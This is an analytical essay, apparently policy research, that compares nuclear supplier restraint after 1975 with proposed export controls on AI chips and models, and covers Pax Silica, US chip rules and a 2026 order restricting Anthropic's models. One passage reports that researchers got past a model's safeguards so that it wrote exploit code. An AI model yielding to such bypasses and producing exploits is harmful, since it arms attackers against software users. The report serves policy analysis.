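In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) listed the countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance from another state between 1945 and 2000. He defined this as weapon designs, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants, and he required two sources for each case.

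| First help | Buyer | Supplier | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | China | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| 1959 | Israel | France | Reprocessing, weapon design |
| 1971 | Japan | France | Reprocessing |
| 1974 | Pakistan | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
| 1975 | Taiwan | France | Reprocessing |
| 1976 | Iraq | Italy | Reprocessing |
| 1979 | Brazil | West Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment |
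| 1980 | Egypt | France | Reprocessing |
| 1984–95 | Iran | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| 1986 | Algeria | China | Reprocessing |
| 1997 | Libya | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
| 1997 | North Korea | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |

Five countries received their first help in the 18 years to 1975 and seven in the 25 years after that, so the rate stayed almost the same, at about one new recipient every three and a half years. But after 1980 the only countries that appear as suppliers of new recipients are China and Pakistan, which were outside the group.

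Kroenig's list has some weaknesses. It includes Egypt as a recipient, yet elsewhere in the article Egypt is his main example of a country that could not find a supplier. It omits Romania, which bought French equipment for handling spent fuel in 1978. It also dates only the first help, so it does not show what was probably the most dangerous transfer of the period. Between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan, already a recipient, highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant worked. China did not join the NPT until 1992, so it broke no export rule that it had accepted.

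Gheorghe reaches a more favourable conclusion from a larger dataset. She used documents from twenty archives to trace the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and plotted the transfers over time. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants dropped sharply after 1975, and most remaining sales were of reactors under safeguards. This shift towards reactors is better evidence that the guidelines had an effect than the overall decline is, because weak demand for nuclear power should have reduced reactor sales too.

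However, Gheorghe counts only whole plants. Pakistan bought its centrifuge plant in parts, so its purchases do not appear in her curve, and some of the fall may reflect buyers switching to parts. She also credits a 1990s ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales, but the group's members never agreed to one.

In practice, members behaved almost as if there were a ban. McGoldrick (2011) found in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* that the few exports of this technology since 1991 had gone openly and legally to countries that already had such plants. For example, Russia built centrifuge plants in China, and Urenco supplied centrifuges to France and the United States.

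### Does foreign help produce bombs?

Holding back these plants could slow the spread of nuclear weapons only if having them made a country more likely to acquire the bomb. Kroenig tested this with yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a hazard model, which estimates a country's chance of acquiring the bomb in a given year if it does not have one yet. He controlled for income, industry, lasting rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and openness to trade.

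Sensitive nuclear help multiplied a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by about eight, though the standard error implies a range from roughly two to nearly thirty. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, help multiplied the chance by a little over four. A basic level of industry had a larger estimated effect, raising the chance about thirtyfold.

These results depend on very few cases. Nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, are on the list of recipients. The other nine recipients had no bomb by 2000. Kroenig dropped the three successful recipients one at a time and still found an effect. But *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation* (Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, 2010) added a broader index of national power to his model and found that help made little difference. Strong countries may both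 attract help and be able to build a bomb without it. With only three cases, though, a single country can change the result, and China's size gives it a very high score on any such index.

Small changes to the list of recipients could strengthen the link between sensitive help and acquiring nuclear weapons. Kroenig treats India as having had no sensitive help, but Gheorghe reports that an American firm helped design India's first reprocessing plant, which produced plutonium in 1964 and later supplied it for the 1974 test. Counting India would make four successful recipients out of thirteen.

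Kemp (2014) raises a different challenge in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. He studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concludes that nearly any state can now build the simple type developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his work, adds that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal resources, and that access to the technology stopped being a real obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, the rules were becoming less effective just as the suppliers completed them.

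Kemp shows what a competent team can do, but many governments that wanted weapons lacked one. Iraq tried at least five ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991, spent billions of dollars, and had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the programme. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and gave it a weapon design, and Israel had a bomb by 1967. Two cases are weak evidence, especially as Israeli aircraft had destroyed Iraq's main reactor. Still, the countries whose centrifuges caused most alarm started with technology from abroad. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) traced it from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

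### Supplier rules or American pressure?

If fewer countries did try to build nuclear weapons, the threat of American sanctions may explain this better than the guidelines do. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and examined South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions had deterred governments from starting weapons programmes but had failed to stop those already under way.

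Sanctions can therefore look useless even when they deter. If ten governments want a bomb and eight of them depend on American trade or protection, those eight may never start a program. The two that do start are the ones that care least about sanctions, so they continue after Washington punishes them, and sanctions appear to have failed every time. Judging export rules by the buyers who were refused has the same problem, because nobody records the orders that governments decided not to place.

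Miller counts South Korea as a success for sanctions, whereas Gheorghe credits the supplier cartel. It is hard to tell which mattered more, because the suppliers held back while Washington was threatening a country that depended on American troops. After South Korea lost the French plant, its scientists continued enrichment experiments in an uninspected laboratory. They found that they could not make enough material for a weapon there, and by 1981 President Chun Doo-hwan had ended the effort. Without the plant, South Korea had only a slower route to a weapon, and the lack of any other foreign source made that route unattractive.

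Richard Cleary, in a study for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, concludes that governments give up making nuclear fuel mainly when they consider their relationship with the United States vital and think fuel-making would endanger it. Export rules probably work best on the same governments. The rules give an ally time to apply pressure, but they don't give a government without such ties a reason to stop wanting a fuel-making plant.

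### What refused buyers did next

Argentina was much less dependent on the United States than South Korea was. In November 1983, weeks before the military government handed over power, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission announced that the country could enrich uranium. Engineers had been working since 1978 on a secret gaseous diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Officials said they had pursued enrichment because the United States had stopped supplying enriched uranium for research reactors.

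The explanation was convenient, since Argentina had long wanted a nuclear industry of its own. But a government that cannot buy fuel does have a practical reason to build an enrichment plant, while one that is refused only the plant can still run its reactors on imported fuel. The London Guidelines restrained sales of plants, while the American law of 1978 also stopped fuel, and the refusal of fuel pushed Argentina toward enrichment.

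Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant was less open to inspection than an imported plant would have been, because nobody had a right to inspect it. It also worked poorly and never produced enriched uranium on the planned scale. Brazil's navy built its centrifuges outside safeguards in the same years. The suppliers' refusal to export delayed inspectors' access by several years, until both countries opened their plants to each other and to the IAEA, but neither country made a bomb.

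Romania's case shows how slowly suppliers adopted restraint. In the mid-1970s its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from spent fuel. He negotiated with an American firm and a French one, and in 1978, the year the London Guidelines appeared, he bought from the French, who offered a better price and less intrusive inspections. In 1983 he ordered his scientists to use the cells to extract plutonium, and two years later they did, although Romania belonged to the NPT. Ceaușescu's overthrow in December 1989 seems enough to explain why Romania's ambitions ended in the 1990s, although Gheorghe credits the suppliers' group. The shortage of willing sellers had probably kept the programme small, however.

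A. Q. Khan's network grew more directly out of suppliers' refusal to sell. Having learned to buy a centrifuge plant piece by piece for Pakistan, he sold the same service to other governments, which paid him a premium because they could not get a plant from any member of the group. Pakistan's government has blamed Khan alone, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this because the government had its own interest in exporting centrifuges.

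The network was hard to stop with export controls because it divided its work among several countries. In October 2003 Western governments seized a cargo of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. A factory in Malaysia, which was not in the group, had made the parts, but the network also used workshops in Turkey and South Africa, which were members. Libya gave up its programme that December without ever having run a large enrichment plant. It had bought designs and machinery but had few people who knew how to use them.

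The device North Korea tested in 2006 used plutonium, although Kroenig and Gheorghe both connect the country's bomb with Pakistani enrichment technology. North Korea made the plutonium in a reactor and a reprocessing plant that it built largely by itself, following designs that European countries had published decades earlier. Changes to the suppliers' rules after 1975 could not have withdrawn those designs. Khan's centrifuges gave North Korea a second source of fissile material.

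These cases suggest that restraint delayed governments that lacked good engineers or could not risk angering Washington. It delayed governments with neither weakness much less, and it pushed some of their work out of inspectors' sight. A delay is an achievement if it lasts long enough for a government to change, as it did in Argentina, Brazil and Romania but not in Pakistan.

### The buyers' objection

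Supplier restraint also burdened countries that had no interest in a bomb. The NPT had promised its members peaceful technology in return for renouncing weapons and accepting inspection. Seven years after the treaty opened for signature, a few exporters met in secret and began to agree on withholding the most sensitive part of that technology. A country could accept every inspection the treaty required and still find that nobody would sell it an enrichment plant, and it had no say in the decision.

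An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of the parties and binds only those that ratify it. The suppliers avoided this procedure by describing their rules as national export policy, which they were legally entitled to do. But if every seller sets the same condition, a country that depends on imports has to meet it just as if it were in the treaty.

The rules also favoured the countries that wrote them. Members that already had enrichment plants kept them and went on selling fuel to other countries. The nuclear-weapon states exempted themselves from the original conditions. Stewart found that when the group drafted its dual-use controls in the early 1990s, Britain's defence ministry worried that members might apply them to nuclear-weapon states and make it harder to buy parts for British bombs. After the group made an exception for India in 2008, treaty members had reason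 to question what they had gained from their own restraint.

Suppliers reply that Article IV recognises a right to develop nuclear energy but does not oblige any government to sell a particular plant. Countries must also comply with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons when they exercise that right. McGoldrick adds that a treaty member could build an enrichment or reprocessing plant, stockpile weapons-usable material, withdraw on three months' notice and make bombs, all without technically violating the NPT.

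Inspections cannot remove that danger, but it applies just as much to Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which have had such plants for decades. The suppliers in effect trust countries that built their plants early and distrust latecomers, a distinction the treaty does not make.

A stronger answer is that most countries do not need these plants. Buying enriched fuel is cheaper than making it for all but the largest nuclear industries, and every country benefits if its neighbours lack the means to make a bomb quickly. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons, because such programmes attract monitoring and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Suppliers can therefore sell reactors fairly freely while refusing to sell the sensitive plants.

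This answer works only if buyers trust the fuel market, and the American and Canadian cut-offs of the 1970s had given them good reason not to. The IAEA has since created a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails through no fault of their own. The reserve received its first fuel in 2019 and holds roughly enough to fill one large reactor.

### What openness and new members changed

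The suppliers published their guidelines in 1978, which let buyers see the conditions they would face, but buyers had no part in writing the guidelines. The group later held seminars for outsiders and sent delegations to explain its rules, though it kept its deliberations confidential.

Wider membership had a greater effect. In the 1970s the United States hesitated to invite Brazil, partly because, as Stewart found, it did not want to discuss Brazilian matters in front of the Soviet Union. Brazil, Argentina, South Africa and South Korea, all once targets of restraint, are now members, and each can block a change in the rules. Brazil and Argentina used this power to win their concession in the 2011 enrichment criteria.

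The group's 48 members are still only about a quarter of the countries in the NPT. Egypt and Indonesia, for example, belong to the treaty and have accepted full-scope safeguards, but have no vote on what the suppliers may sell them. They can apply to join if they become exporters of nuclear goods, which is hard for a country to do if existing exporters will not supply it with the technology.

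## Could the makers of AI chips act as a supplier group?

Developers buy tens of thousands of specialised chips to train and run the most advanced AI models, and very few companies can make these chips. Several writers on AI policy therefore think the governments of chipmaking countries could agree on who may buy them and on what conditions, as nuclear exporters did after 1975.

### What the proposals take from the nuclear rules

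*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT's export rule. Members would sell large quantities of top AI chips only to countries that a new international agency had found to be following its safeguards on AI development. Like full-scope safeguards, this condition would apply to how a country regulates all its advanced AI development, not just to the imported chips. Each chip would have an identity number, and sellers would report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks a basic registry would need reports from only six companies: the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

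*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, and cites the NSG as a precedent. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if moved to a forbidden country. These controls are aimed mainly at terrorists and small hostile states. The great powers would restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seemed too dangerous.

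*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the suppliers as well. Its "Compute Pause Button" includes hardware that stops a training run at a set amount of computation, and caps on chip production. The NSG never asked its members to limit their own enrichment, and buyers resented that. A pause that applied to everyone would address that complaint, but suppliers would have to give up far more than some export orders.

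When the seven suppliers of the London Club first met in 1975, the IAEA had existed for eighteen years, so they could demand inspections as a condition of sale. A chip group could not do the same, because no international agency inspects data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods for monitoring or limiting the use of AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres and measure their power consumption today, but the methods that a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chips that count calculations, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such meters and another four years for enough chips to carry them. If the work had begun when the study appeared in April 2026, enough chips would carry meters some time between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, a chip group could refuse sales or accept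 promises that it had limited means of checking.

Ansari compares the meters to IAEA verification, which aims to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, so they would not have to be tamper-proof. Buyers may object more strongly to chips that a foreign government can switch off. Remote shutdown would give the chipmaking countries, above all the United States, control over other countries' data centres, whereas the IAEA cannot shut down a reactor. One proposed design would require several governments to approve certain training runs, but nobody has worked it out in detail.

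### How the two supply chains compare

Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC dominates leading-chip manufacturing, and its only rivals outside China are Samsung and Intel. Each dual-use good on the NSG's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, according to figures Belfield cites, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Nearly all of these chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield's figures date from 2024 or earlier, but ASML and TSMC remain bottlenecks.

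This comparison makes chips look easier to control than they are. Dual-use goods have more sellers than any other part of the nuclear trade. Only a handful of countries have ever exported enrichment or reprocessing plants, and those plants are a better match for ASML's machines. Chips also leave the factory for other companies, which build them into servers, resell them and rent them out. A government trying to control chips at that stage has much the same problem as Britain had with inverters in the 1970s.

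| | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | A few countries, but many firms make usable parts | One to three firms at many steps, but many resellers |
| Ordinary demand | Few countries need a plant | Companies and governments almost everywhere want chips |
| Useful life | Decades | A few years at the leading edge |
| Amount needed for serious harm | One plant can be enough | Probably thousands of chips or more |
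| Use from abroad | Buyer can import reactor fuel instead | Buyer can rent chips and take away the trained model |
| Inspection | IAEA | No international agency |

A chip group would have some advantages. Leading chip factories are few and enormous. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, whereas a centrifuge plant can fit into an ordinary industrial building. A small leak also matters less, because a thousand smuggled chips are only a small part of what a leading developer uses. Belfield therefore thinks random audits would probably catch diversion on a dangerous scale. He and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that the most advanced AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so controls could leave almost all of the chip trade alone.

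### Demand, rental and smuggling

However, the few chips that matter are extremely valuable. Nvidia's revenue exceeded $200 billion in its financial year to January 2026. Nuclear suppliers could refuse to sell a reprocessing plant and still sell the reactors that most customers wanted. A chipmaker can't separate safe products from dangerous ones in this way, because a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same chip. In terms of the two-supplier example, a chipmaker would profit much more than a nuclear supplier from breaking an agreement not to sell.

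Suppliers can sell slower chips instead, but the line between slow and fast keeps moving. After the first American limits in 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below them, so Washington tightened the limits a year later. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computation. A chip group would have to revise its list constantly, whereas the London Club's trigger list went unchanged through the 1980s. On the other hand, refusing to sell chips takes effect sooner because chips become obsolete quickly. Pakistan could keep using its centrifuge designs for decades, but Belfield points out that a country cannot easily stockpile chips, since newer ones overtake them within a few years.

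Renting chips is harder to deal with. A country that buys reactor fuel instead of an enrichment plant gets little closer to a bomb, but a company that rents chips in another country can train a model there and take it home, which may be all it needs. The owner of the data centre can see who its customers are and cut them off, but a customer can divide its work among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, into 58 jobs and kept each one below a reporting limit. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, using new methods that need less communication between sites, though it is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest models.

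Belfield wrote in 2024 that, according to most assessments, smuggling was small in scale and China was years, if not decades, from making its own leading chips. Both judgements now look less certain. By November 2026 American officials were worried enough about diversion to require licences for five more countries. Assessments of China's progress vary widely. Ansari quotes one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is "generations behind" in important areas and another that Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. By late 2025 Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

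A game-theoretic study that Ansari summarises finds that very strict controls can speed up a rival's own development, while loose ones encourage evasion. Brazil and Argentina similarly built enrichment plants after foreign suppliers proved unreliable. But China had been investing heavily in chips long before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only reason for its progress.

### What Washington has done since 2022

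In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, at first largely alone. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, after American lobbying. The three most important countries for such machines then had roughly similar policies.

The United States also claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology. It had no such power in 1975, when it could not stop France from selling a French reprocessing plant. TSMC has to follow American rules on advanced chips whatever Taiwan's government decides. The United States therefore needs a supplier group less for chips than it did for nuclear plants, and other governments have less say.

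The United States has changed its own policy several times since then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the course as "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences for chip exports to most of them. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was much more powerful than the chips previously allowed, to approved customers in China, and that the government would take a quarter of the revenue. In March 2026 officials drafted a new plan for worldwide licensing, but the rule they issued in November was narrower.

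That rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except to companies with American headquarters or an American parent. A supplier also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence.

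The threshold for "significant" computing equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. At typical efficiency, those chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. The limit therefore affects Chinese customers that use far less computing than the leading developers. But officials add data centres together only if they are linked, so a customer could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected companies.

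### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the nearest thing to a London Club for chips. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, describes a reliable supply chain as "indispensable to our mutual economic security" and covers minerals and energy as well as chips. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the group's membership by the summer of 2026 at 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands among the members.

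On 15 November 2026 ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed to protect two kinds of assets. One is sensitive technology, including materials, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity, that could give a hostile country military advantage or economic leverage. The other is critical infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national policies and proposed five working groups:

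- policies that favour innovation;
- adoption of advanced AI in important industries;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs;
- security and resilience of advanced AI.

The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but by mid-November public records did not show how much of that money Congress had approved or officials had spent.

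Bean reports that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still defends it as the best placed of the available groups. The London Guidelines were also non-binding, but they listed goods and set specific conditions of sale. The San Francisco signatories have agreed only on broad categories, so two of them could treat the same order differently and both claim to be following the declaration. The declaration could matter much more if the working groups turned those categories into a list with common licensing conditions. The London Club took about seven months to produce its first agreed text, and Pax Silica is only a year old.

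### Would the members hold back?

A supplier group needs the main suppliers as members, and the San Francisco signatories do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, the homes of ASML and TSMC. Japan and South Korea may hesitate to accept costly limits that Dutch companies can avoid, just as West Germany would not join the London talks without France. American authority over foreign-made chips partly fills this gap, but it is a poor basis for a voluntary group.

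Each member must also expect to lose more from a sale than it earns. American officials fear that China will use advanced AI against the United States. Belfield thinks other chipmaking countries share some of this concern and value their alliance with Washington. But China is a large market for their chips and machines, and its military use of AI may threaten the Netherlands less than it threatens the United States. Washington may have to offer such countries something or pressure them, as with West Germany's sale to Brazil.

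It does both through Pax Silica. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter that offers members AI investment opportunities and would exclude countries that also join China's competing initiative. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. In August, only Kazakhstan, an important source of minerals, belonged to both.

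American sales to China weaken the case for restraint by others. Defenders of the H200 decision argue that selling keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, much as West Germany argued that its plants would bind Brazil. A Dutch or Japanese company could use the same argument to defend its own sales. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, also called for the United States to win the race for market share and make American-led systems "the global default". Such remarks could make other countries suspect that Washington wants its rivals' business, a suspicion that Kissinger's advisers had tried to avoid.

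Members also need to know what the others have refused to sell. The published accounts of the San Francisco Declaration mention nothing like the NSG's denial notices, though the working group on supply chains could create something similar. The State Department has invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama with up to $50 million. That system might reveal some smuggling, but Japan would not learn from it why South Korea had refused a customer.

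Buyers will accept conditions more readily if they can rely on the supply. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department filed its rule requiring licences for chips going there. The rule also restored licensing for a group of countries that includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Washington therefore thinks it has to check three of the nine partners as customers. That may be prudent, since chips do leak through trading hubs, but it could drive customers to other suppliers, as the fuel cut-offs of the 1970s did.

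### A coalition against one supplier

The Soviet Union was in the London Club from its first meeting. It and the United States were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, so they could agree on what to withhold from others. China is not in Pax Silica, and the coalition's main purpose is to compete with it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but Beijing took it to be aimed at China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. In July Xi Jinping had launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

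In this respect Pax Silica is closer to CoCom, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War. CoCom lasted until 1994, so a group can maintain restraint for decades without including its rival. Unlike Pax Silica, though, CoCom had agreed lists of restricted goods and a veto over exceptions.

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness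 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). A three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin that day also brought no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

Belfield expects China to stay outside a chip agreement because of its rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger at the existing controls and American fears of espionage. He argues that his proposal would still treat China better than current policy does, because China could regain access to chips by accepting verified safeguards. To do so, it would have to let an agency backed by its rivals examine its most valuable data centres, and it has less reason to agree as its own chips improve.

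Suppliers may eventually need China's consent to keep AI chips from other buyers, though not to keep them from China itself. If Chinese companies begin to export competitive AI chips in quantity, a country that Washington refuses can order from them, much as Libya turned to Pakistan's A. Q. Khan for centrifuges. The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to deny chips to terrorists and small hostile states would face the same problem, though it offers the United States and China something they both want. If the two governments are willing to discuss sales to third countries through their new safety channel, those talks could prepare the way for an agreement on chips, as the Soviet-American notes of 1974 did for the London meetings.

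## Could suppliers restrain the spread of AI models?

Chip controls limit who can train an advanced AI model. Once a developer has trained one, it can send the model abroad as a file or let foreign customers use it over the internet. The file holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A developer that sells access keeps the weights on its own servers, so customers see only the model's answers.

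| | Published weights | Access through a service |
|---|---|---|
| Closest nuclear export | Drawings of a plant | Reactor fuel |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | No | Yes, within hours |
| Can the supplier monitor its use? | No | Yes |
| What the user can copy | The whole model | The answers |
| What the user still needs | Chips | Continued supply |

A reprocessing plant stays where the buyer builds it, and inspectors can visit. Model weights are more like the plant's drawings, because anyone can easily copy them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Weights are also easier to use than drawings. Pakistan had Urenco's centrifuge designs in 1974 and needed about four years to get working machines, whereas a company with enough chips can run a downloaded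 model within days. The London Guidelines' rule on copies would not help, because it relied on a promise from the buyer's government, and people who download a model need no government's permission.

Access to an AI model is more like nuclear fuel, because the supplier can stop providing it. India could keep running its Tarapur reactors on American fuel it already had, but a customer of an AI service loses the model as soon as the supplier cuts off access. The supplier can also look for misuse, somewhat as an inspector does.

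### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

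The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. After further tests, it reported that every model it had tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit.

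If so, foreign attackers could get everything the order withheld from them elsewhere. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) gives this as the reason the restriction was hard to sustain. The government had a better case for controlling Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. But the Amazon method did not unlock those abilities.

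The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, though at first only some American organisations got Mythos 5 back. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. The order therefore led to a stronger safeguard, but it also made the models unavailable for nearly three weeks.

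### Is access an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

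Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But users of Fable 5 never see its weights or source code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

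Rozenshtein still finds the government's legal position plausible, because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped a user build a cyber weapon. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. This objection seems right, though the government could draft a narrower letter.

The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list of the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the repeal in November 2026 removed them, according to Morrison Foerster. Every nuclear exporter could see in advance from the suppliers' trigger list which goods needed safeguards, whereas an American AI developer may learn of a restriction only when a letter arrives from the bureau. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that such letters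 did not need review by other departments. He added that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the government's voluntary review.

### Allies as customers

Foreign politicians responded within hours. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight" (Rennolds, *'Wake-up call'*, 2026). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, criticised overreliance on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts that in early June, shortly before the order, the European Union had negotiated an agreement with Anthropic to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions.

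Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the damage from the order with that of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance made European customers look for other suppliers. He counts 46 countries funding some 135 AI projects of their own. Governments must have started many of these before June, so the figure is evidence of widespread distrust, but not that the order caused it.

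The European Union and several European governments still joined the American-led Pax Silica group that same month. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, who wanted partners to apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed". He was asking for the kind of say in the controls that the seven founders of the London Club had and their customers lacked.

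European researchers disagreed about what to do next, according to The Decoder. Some wanted heavy joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Nuclear buyers sought similar assurances of fuel supply in the 1970s. Contracts would give limited protection, since Anthropic's customers also had contracts and an export order overrides them.

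### Competition from open weights

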